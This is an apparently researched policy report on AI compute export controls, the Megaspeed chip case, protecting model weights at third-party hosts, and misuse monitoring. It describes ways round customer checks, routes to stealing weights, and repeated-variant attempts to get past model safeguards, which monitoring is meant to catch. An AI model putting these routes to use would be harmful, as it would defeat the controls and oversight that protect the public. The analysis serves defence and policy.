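|---|---|---|
| BIS affiliates rule | Whether companies on the Entity List own at least 50% of the customer | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| BIS ultimate-parent test | Whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | In force |
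| Anthropic's sales policy | Whether companies from places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, own more than 50% of the customer | In force since September 2025 |
| Nvidia's reported condition | Whether an operator sells at least 51% of its services to non-Chinese companies | Reported for new contracts only |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) added two months.

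The rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed companies. It also counts shares held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). For example, if listed company A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C, then B is restricted, and so is C because B owns more than half of it. This holds even though multiplying the shares gives A only 36% of C.

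The ultimate-parent test avoids this arithmetic, but it works best when one company is clearly at the top. Suppose C has its headquarters in Singapore, two Chinese companies each own 30% of it, and many small investors own the rest. C may have no ultimate parent in China, in which case it could rent any amount of compute without passing the test in section 744.24. Anthropic's policy would exclude C because Chinese companies together own 60% of it. The affiliates rule would restrict C only if both shareholders were on the Entity List and the suspension had ended.

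A company can also move its headquarters, and a US address does not rule out links to China. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) covers one report on such links.

Nvidia's reported condition applies to an operator's whole business. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays a Financial Times account based on five people familiar with the matter. They said Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally and that it did not affect existing contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. No text has been published, so it is unclear whether the 49% refers to revenue, chip hours or something else.

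An operator can meet Nvidia's condition while exceeding the BIS limit, or fail the condition while staying under the limit. An operator with 12,600 chips of 40,000 TPP each could rent 49% of them to Chinese companies and meet the condition, although the rented chips would total about 247 million TPP, or twenty times the BIS limit. An operator whose only business was renting 400 H100s to one Chinese company would be well below the BIS limit but would fail the condition.

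When the sale goes through R, all these tests depend on R's answers. If O counts R as a non-Chinese customer, C's use will improve O's score under Nvidia's condition, no matter who owns C.

### Ways around the checks, and what they cost

**Shell companies.** C's owners may hide behind companies that exist only on paper. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make this harder. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register now does little to reveal who owns an American shell company. US banks still have to ask many business customers about their owners, though WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal to change how often they must ask.

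Egan and Heim's other answer is that so few customers want very large amounts of compute that officials could investigate them individually. This is a good answer for a company renting tens of thousands of chips, but a poor one at the scale of section 744.24, where 759 H100s are enough to pass the limit.

**Split purchases.** American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making several smaller ones. Compute customers could likewise split a large purchase among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two firms which customers they share without revealing the rest. Competing firms would need assurance that this did not break antitrust law. If C buys from one operator through R and from another through a different reseller, C is on neither operator's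 list, so the resellers would also have to take part in the comparison.

Verifying a customer's identity does not show what the customer will do with the chips. Operators can ask, but they have trouble checking the answer, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to stop even the operator from looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim point out that a customer's order gives some indication of its intended use, since large training runs need many closely connected chips. The operator would see this if a reseller ordered a whole cluster for one customer, but not if that customer's work were scattered among that of the reseller's other customers.

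When the Commerce Department first asked for views in 2021, some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop hackers, who know how to get round them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but thought its measures would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks despite their limits, but wanted BIS to postpone the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Their position seems more reasonable, because although a hacker with a stolen identity may pass, a company that plans to rent hundreds of chips for a year would have to keep any false story going through contracts, payments and renewals.

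A full check raises privacy concerns because it can collect the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a company's owners. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, warned that the proposal would harm users around the world who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. Resellers also worry that an operator that receives R's customer list could approach those customers itself. The banking approach would remove much of this concern, since R would keep the file and produce it only on request.

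**Cost.** Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller bill for compute, because their threshold would catch few customers and the biggest cloud companies could absorb the work. That expectation does not carry over to the 2024 proposal, which covered ordinary rented servers as well as AI chips. In 2021 some commenters also warned that the threat of blocked accounts could drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

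Egan and Heim suggested a compromise of light checks for everyone and full checks only for large users. Most operators could afford this, but the small resellers with the least money for checks may most need to make them.

Banks' history suggests that enforcement matters as much as the wording of the duty. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compute resellers would probably comply just as rarely if nobody inspected them.

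## One chain traced from Nvidia to the customers of Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out over the internet. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia.

The chain starts with Nvidia and passes through Megaspeed to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix keeps its chips in other companies' data centres, including DayOne's and, reportedly, YTL's. The reported customer is Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. If the reports are right, Megaspeed knew who its customer was, unlike the operator in the invented chain, so better customer checks would have changed little here.

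### Smuggling and renting

The case involves two separate accusations. One is that somebody moved chips from South-east Asia into China. Such transfers have needed a US licence since October 2022. The other is that Megaspeed let a Chinese company use chips that stayed in Malaysia. This kind of remote use was generally lawful until the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

US officials have publicly pursued only the first accusation, and only as a suspicion. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had been investigating "potential export control violations" since 2024 and that Justice now led a criminal investigation. A week later, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found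 no report of criminal charges and notes that BIS did not say any diversion had happened.

Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. This is a serious lead, but it does not establish that the chips came through Megaspeed. The evidence for renting is stronger. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records and found several agreements with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit.

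Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba's denial covers smuggling, but it is compatible with Apex having rented a great deal of compute in Malaysia.

Different firms would have to answer for each accusation:

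| Firm | Chips moved to China | Chips rented to Alibaba before 19 November 2026 | The same rental afterwards, above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Only if it knew or avoided knowing | No | Needs a licence for new deliveries that it knows are for this use |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Yes, if they sent or sold them on | No | Must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Landlords | Only if they knowingly stored or serviced them | No | Probably not |
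| Apex | Yes, if it ordered or received them | No, unless it really bought the machines | No |
| Lenders | Only if they knowingly financed them | No | No |

### Nvidia

Bloomberg reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation. A company that new has no accounts or trading record, so Nvidia could have checked little beyond the people behind it and their plans.

US law did not require much more. Nvidia needed no licence to supply a company in Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer's ultimate parent was in China or another listed place, though it had to look into warning signs. One such sign was Megaspeed's reported origin as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company. BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed. If a Chinese company had still been its ultimate parent, shipments of advanced chips to it would have needed a licence from November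 2023. The two departments did not allege in their statement that one was.

Nvidia reportedly received a request from investigators in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and put the company on its "no sell" list in June. BIS did not restrict sales to Megaspeed by name for another 17 months. Until then, the only general ban was Nvidia's own, which bound distributors and server makers only as far as their contracts with Nvidia required. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told *The New York Times* that staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found a small commercial cloud operating within the rules. A site visit can confirm that machines are where they should be, but it provides little evidence of who is using them.

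### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The records Reuters saw cover about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. That total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and may count the same money more than once, so it is not the value of the chips. Apex's share included billions of dollars in refundable deposits, along with agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity until 2028.

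If Apex's deposits were rent paid in advance, nobody needed a licence. If they bought the machines and Apex had sole use of them for years, BIS could argue that Megaspeed had supplied chips to a Chinese-owned company. Doing so already required a licence, even when the chips stayed in Malaysia. The word "refundable" favours Megaspeed, because a buyer would normally keep the machines rather than get its money back. The terms on who controlled the machines would settle the question, but they are not public.

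Outsiders could have discovered some of this. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) traces the financing through company filings that a supplier, landlord or bank could also have read. It also reports that Megaspeed's Singapore office showed no signs of activity when a reporter visited in October 2025.

*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) quotes the Malaysian trade ministry as saying that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips and installs them in rented data centres. The ministry said that its officials had routinely visited these sites and that it had not cleared Megaspeed of wrongdoing. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required firms to give notice before sending American AI chips out of the country, but no Malaysian rule required Speedmatrix to report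 who used the chips remotely.

Reuters also found about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If Speedmatrix ran the machines and billed its parent, an inspector in Malaysia could have read every Speedmatrix invoice without seeing Alibaba's name.

### The landlords

*The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because under the rules of the time a landlord could lawfully house rented-out chips without knowing who used them.

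DayOne, a data-centre company headquartered in Singapore, rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The type of chip is not public. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could power about 10,000 Blackwell chips, whose total processing performance would be about 33 times the limit in section 744.24.

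Neither landlord had a legal duty to identify its tenant's customers. Either could have used the lease to require the tenant to name them, and the use of that much power for AI chips was an obvious reason to ask. DayOne also had a public warning, because newspapers had reported the US investigation by October 2025.

Newspaper reports may also have changed the landlords' legal position. After November 2026, a landlord like YTL can no longer easily say it had no reason to suspect a Chinese user, though it still transfers no chips.

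### From the listing to the end of the lease

BIS filed the Entity List additions on 23 November 2026, covering seven companies: Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand), Swiftdata and Apex. By default, BIS will refuse licences to supply them.

The list has gaps. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries and BIS named at most five, so two or more may remain unlisted if they still exist. The affiliates rule is suspended, but it would otherwise cover any that Megaspeed owns by half or more. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although it is an Indonesian company. The Washington think tank CSIS had already warned in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, while smuggling networks kept changing their intermediaries.

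The next day, Malaysia's trade and industry ministry said that the country's investment authority would tell every data-centre operator about the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide services to them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The advice is not binding, but it covers more than the US listing does. The Entity List restricts the supply of American goods and technology, and a lease of floor space, power and cooling normally counts as neither. Malaysia had a strong reason to act quickly, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in its November rule that it would consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

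DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day, 24 November, to tell them that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix and would formally end the relationship within 90 days, by late February 2027. The Business Times' sources said DayOne needed to do this to persuade investors to reconsider its prospects.

### Two similar chains

*The Wall Street Journal* described a shorter chain in November 2025. Aivres, a US server company partly owned by the Chinese server maker Inspur, sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Indosat then rented them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement appears to have been lawful, because Inspur's Entity List listing did not extend to its American affiliate and INF Tech was only renting. Indosat owned and hosted the chips and knew its customer, so the firm with the information could also switch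 the machines off. The cluster's total processing performance is nearly eight times the new limit, so Indosat would now need a licence to keep supplying it to INF Tech. New chips for Indonesia generally need a licence whoever the customer is.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run in Japan by Datasection, a former marketing-data company. Tencent went through a third company rather than signing with Datasection. Like O in the invented chain, Datasection had a middleman as its customer, although since the report it would find it hard to claim it did not know about Tencent. The chips come to about 50 times the limit. Japan is not among the five countries where BIS requires a licence for almost every buyer, so the main control on this chain is section 744.24, which depends on what Datasection and its suppliers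 know about the third company's customer.

### Who paid

The first firms harmed had no reported part in the case. On 13 November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). BIS had not yet released its rule, and the Entity List additions were ten days away. Banks were reacting to the scandal and to the likelihood of new controls, and a developer with only American tenants could lose its loan as easily as one with Chinese tenants.

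DayOne gave up little business by dropping Speedmatrix. DayOne (2026) had announced in October that customers were paying for more than a gigawatt of its capacity, so Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts made up less than 2%. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's Malaysian loans had just risen to $7.2 billion, with seven banks providing the latest part. Its plans to list shares are on hold, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). With that much debt, DayOne had far more to gain from keeping its lenders happy than from keeping one lease. A small landlord with Speedmatrix as its main tenant would have had much more reason to wait before ending the contracts.

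Megaspeed is losing its landlords and its access to new American hardware, although no court has found that it broke the law. Alibaba stands to lose capacity it had reserved until 2028 and may have trouble recovering its deposits from Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, so the listing cost it little.

In effect, lenders and landlords enforced a standard that the law had never given them. They did it faster than any licensing office could have, which is an argument for involving them. But they did little during the 17 months when Nvidia was refusing to sell to Megaspeed and US agents were investigating it. They acted once the story was on front pages and BIS had published a list of names, so their judgement depended on other people's information. They also offer no appeal, and they have little reason to distinguish a company that smuggled chips from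 one that rented them out legally.

Ending the lease does not settle where the chips end up either. Speedmatrix still owns whatever it installed at DayOne and must now move the machines out of a known building while Malaysia is advising every other landlord to refuse them. For officials who fear that the chips will disappear into China, this may be the riskiest moment in the chain. Neither DayOne nor its banks have a legal duty to find out where the machines go next.

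## Protecting model weights in a building run by another firm

Unlike the chips in the Megaspeed case, which an inspector can count, model weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. The owner may never notice the theft, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons.

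### Why the host needs a copy

To produce each piece of a language model's answer, chips multiply numbers that represent the conversation by the model's weights. The chips read the weights from their own memory because fetching them from another building each time would take far longer than the calculation. The machines that answer users therefore hold the weights, ordinarily unencrypted while they work. Calculating with encrypted numbers is possible, but far too slow for a frontier model.

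D, the developer in the invented chain, could keep its weights at home and answer foreign users' questions from there. The text needs little bandwidth, and crossing an ocean adds only a fraction of a second. But D may have no spare chips at home, and some customers will only buy a service that processes their data in their own region. BIS accepted in 2025 that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A popular model also needs many copies of its weights, since each group of chips running it needs its own copy.

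Developers have sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops too. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts that developers will restrict closed weights to data centres. That would remove one weak point, but the weights' security would depend more on the firms that run the data centres.

### Who can reach the weights

Several groups have physical access. The landlord's guards, electricians and cooling engineers enter the building, and the operator's technicians open the servers. The firms that built, shipped and installed the servers also handled them earlier.

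Administrative access belongs mainly to the operator, whose staff control the software that the developer's software runs on. The developer's engineers also have it and log in from another country. Many more people have some form of network access, including the operator's network staff, suppliers who maintain equipment remotely and every user who can send the model a question.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the main routes to theft as insiders, supply-chain tampering, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels and inputs designed to compromise the model. A side channel leaks information through a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use. Hosting a model in another firm's building opens most of these routes to people the developer did not hire or vet, though it adds no new ones.

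A host may also learn how a model works without copying its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal techniques for improving AI systems, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these techniques. The software that D installs on O's machines may contain such techniques.

### The defences, and who must carry them out

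Site and staff security comes first, and the AI developer can do almost none of it. The landlord controls entry to the building, while the operator controls entry to its own rooms and decides whom to employ there. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data-centre developers to allocate security duties by contract and to find out who makes, updates and services the power, cooling and control systems. The landlord usually buys those systems, so an operator that rents its building would have to ask the landlord for that information.

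The next defence is to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. The developer can do this itself, but the protection depends on who holds the key. A dishonest administrator at the operator may be able to unlock the file if the operator's own key service holds the key. If the developer holds it, someone who takes a disk gets only unreadable data. Neither arrangement protects weights once a chip has decrypted them for use.

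Confidential computing extends the protection to weights in use. The chip has to prove its state before the developer releases the key:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity into each chip and keeps a record against which others can check it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip records which software it has loaded and signs a report with that identity.
3. The developer's key server checks that the chip is genuine and that the software is on an approved list.
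4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can read, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The operator has to buy suitable machines, turn the feature on and keep the software up to date. The developer runs the key server and decides which software to approve. This keeps the operator's administrators from accessing the weights, even though they still run the machines. The developer can also withhold a new key after a dispute, which would stop a restarted machine from loading the model. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial versions are not built to withstand physical attacks, so the developer must still trust anyone who can handle the machines.

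Limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than 11 days and still allow 250 answers of 4,000 characters every second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

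Limiting how much data can leave suits AI data centres because it does not require inspecting the traffic. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not work at the speeds AI needs, and that shutting machines down to investigate wastes expensive compute. But the operator runs the network, so it has to impose the limit. It cannot apply a low limit to the whole site, because customers who rent bare chips need to move large files, so the machines that hold the weights need a separate network.

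The developer relies on audits to find out whether the operator has done all this. Large cloud companies usually give every customer the same independent certificate instead of letting each one inspect the building. These certificates cover general security practice, and auditors see a site only at certain times. Confidential computing provides more recent evidence, but only about the chip and its software, so it can't show whether the landlord's guards check badges at night.

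### RAND's five security levels

A developer also needs to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

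| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable cyber organisations, such as leading states' intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same organisations |

Work on SL5, the highest level, has since moved from description to design. In March 2025 a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, began bringing together security staff from AI developers, government and firms that rent out data-centre space. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, published in March 2026. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

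Their design puts the weights in an enclave inside a single building. Only approved and signed software runs there, and a physical limit on the connection stops anyone from sending the weights out quickly. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. The building follows parts of the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter the protected area unescorted, and they work in pairs. Suppliers must also pass the draft's requirements down to their own contractors.

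A landlord and an operator could meet these requirements only if they had planned the building around them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. That problem is greater where employees of three firms share a site. Under the draft, the whole protected network is also cut off from outside networks. The draft is meant for developing models and using them internally, so a developer that kept a model under these conditions could not sell access to it from O's machines.

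Standards for lower levels may be more useful to operators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in July 2026 whose agenda (NIST, 2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from the same month, compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protection. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach the highest level. None of this work yet places any obligation on operators.

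### What developers promise about cloud partners

Developers' published documents only briefly cover the security of model weights in other firms' buildings. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. When Anthropic began to apply that standard in May 2025, its promise to stop attackers excluded sophisticated insiders. If a cloud partner's administrators count as insiders, the exclusion covers many of the people who gain access through hosting. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

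According to Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock platform, Amazon copies a developer's model into accounts that Amazon's own staff run and the developer cannot access. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the environment where its weights are in use. The developer has to rely on Amazon's assurances and its contract with Amazon.

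In 2024, OpenAI called for chips that would decrypt weights only after proving their identity, along with better isolation between customers and new audit standards for AI. Such statements show that developers understand the problem, but outsiders can learn little from them about how well any particular partner protects the weights. Companies have an understandable reason to keep those details from attackers.

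### Whom the law binds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duty applies wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

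Providers can follow the safety and security chapter of the code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it commit to keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and using confidential computing where appropriate. They also commit to restricting entry to data centres and inspecting them for unauthorised people and devices, which they can do only through the other firm when it runs the building.

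California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

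New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 called for protecting models "within the large developer's control", without making clear whether that included a copy on a host's machines. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, though developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

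None of the three laws directly binds a host just for storing someone else's weights. Google, for example, has duties under Article 55 for its own Gemini models, but hosting Claude does not make it the provider of Claude. A host could become a provider by retraining a model so extensively that EU regulators treated the result as a new model. General EU cybersecurity law covers cloud companies and data centres in the Union but has no specific requirements for weights.

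One good reason to put the duty on the developer is that it knows which file is valuable and how much harm its theft could do, while an operator that does not inspect customers' data might not know that it is storing a frontier model. This reason is much weaker once the developer has told the operator what the file is, because the operator then knows what it must protect, and it controls several defences that the developer cannot run.

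### The export control that BIS removed

The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some legal pressure on hosts. In January 2025 it added an entry to the US control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. The entry left out models weaker than the best one with published weights, because a thief would gain little from them. It also did not restrict letting foreign users query a model over the internet.

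A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS intended to refuse most applications for destinations other than the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in those places could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided the exporter ensured that they had specified security measures. A British operator such as Nscale could therefore have received weights in Portugal. BIS would probably have refused a licence for a Portuguese-owned operator in the same building, because Portugal was not on the list.

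The exporter would have carried the main duty, but an operator that wanted to host a frontier model would also have had to meet the conditions and get permission to pass the weights on. None of these requirements took effect, because BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, and in January 2026 for the security conditions on weights.

The November 2026 rule removed the entry. According to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), BIS also deleted the licence requirement for weights, their legal definition and the provision that extended the control to models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. It also removed a warning to cloud companies that train models for foreign-owned customers. Gayed welcomes the repeal and describes the control as central planning that drove allied governments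 towards non-US hardware suppliers.

That criticism applies more to the rule's limits on chips than to its control on weights, which covered only a few companies' best models. A stronger objection is that a licence does not prevent theft. The useful part was the condition that the host be secure, which BIS could have kept while dropping the ban on most countries. Some security conditions may return through agreements with approved data centres, but the repeal left no general requirement for a developer to check a foreign host before sending it a frontier model.

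Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology under US export law, even without an entry on the control list. If so, developers need a licence to send weights to embargoed countries or to companies on the Entity List, but not to most other destinations unless BIS tells them otherwise.

BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. Lawfare reported in October that the models returned on 1 July. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the legal basis, mainly because BIS had long held that using software remotely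 was not an export. That objection would be much weaker if BIS sent such a letter about a copy of the weights on a foreign host's disks. But letters reach one company at a time, and a developer that has not received one can choose its host freely.

The remote-access rule does not fill this gap, because the test in section 744.24 is based on chips. If someone stole D's weights from O and a Chinese company ran them on chips it already had, the company would not be using any of O's compute.

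### D and O

Suppose D sells its model in the EU and is large enough for California's law to apply. The EU and California laws then bind D wherever O's machines are. Neither law binds O, whose duties to protect the weights come from its contract with D and from any general security law in its own country. D's security requirements cover L's guards and engineers only if O agrees to impose them on L through a flow-down clause.

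The developer can hold the encryption keys itself, approve the software and refuse to send weights to machines without confidential computing. The building's operator has to keep the developer's machines on a separate network, limit what leaves that network and control who handles the hardware. The developer should ask for a right to inspect these arrangements. The operator may resist if the developer is a small customer, but a developer that brings in most of the operator's revenue can probably insist.

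The contract must also cover what happens after a theft. Suppose an administrator at O gets past these defences and copies the weights. The EU code of practice gives D five days to report such a breach, and under the California law D may have nothing to report unless someone is hurt. Neither deadline starts until D learns of the breach, and O may be the only firm with records of the copying. O has no duty under either law to tell D or a regulator, so D needs a clause requiring O to report suspected breaches within hours.

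Even a good contract would not let D recover the weights. D could sue O, but hosting contracts commonly cap damages at an amount tied to the fees, which may be far less than the model cost to train. D might therefore give O an older model and run its newest one in buildings D controls, though service would be slower and D would lose customers who need their data to stay in the region.

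## Watching for misuse when a model is sold through another company

Even if D's weights are secure on O's machines, a customer with an ordinary account can use the model to run a fraud or plan a cyberattack. Some firm has to watch for this misuse. D knows best how people abuse its model, but when O sells access, D may never see what customers type.

### From a log to a closed account

Monitoring usually has five steps:

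1. A firm logs prompts and answers, together with the account and the time, and keeps them for a fixed period.
2. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious content, score the traffic, either while the model is answering or later, using the logs.
3. Staff read what the classifiers have flagged and decide whether it is real misuse.
4. The firm questions the customer, blocks some requests or closes the account.
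5. The firm warns others that may meet the same customer, such as rival developers, cloud companies and the police.

Step 3 needs people because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The wording of a request also often doesn't show whether it is harmful. The AWS Public Sector Blog, published by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), acknowledges that safety filters cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, for example when a police analyst studies threatening messages.

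The logs matter because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A classifier that keeps no record of past requests treats these as 300 separate events, but one with access to the logs can detect repeated attempts from a single account.

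Which firm can take each step depends on how the customer reaches the model or the chips:

| Step | Developer's own service | Model platform | Reseller behind the platform | Operator renting out bare chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Developer | Platform, if the terms allow it | Platform, under the reseller's name; the reseller may keep its own logs | Operator, but only hours, chips and network traffic |
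| Classifiers | Developer | Platform, developer or both | Platform, on the reseller's mixed traffic | Operator, on activity patterns only |
| Human review | Developer's staff | Usually the platform's staff | Platform's staff, who don't know the final customer | Nobody reads the content |
| Action | Developer closes the user's account | Platform closes the customer's account | Platform can close the reseller's account; only the reseller can close the final customer's | Operator closes its customer's account |
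| Warnings | Developer | Platform tells its customer, and perhaps the developer | Platform tells the reseller, which may tell nobody | Operator tells its customer |

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Bedrock, Amazon's model platform, used to keep customers' prompts from model developers, and many companies had approved it for that reason. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this changed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review some. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that this made Bedrock "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Another user, who handled health data, had the contract US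 law requires for such data with AWS but not with Anthropic.

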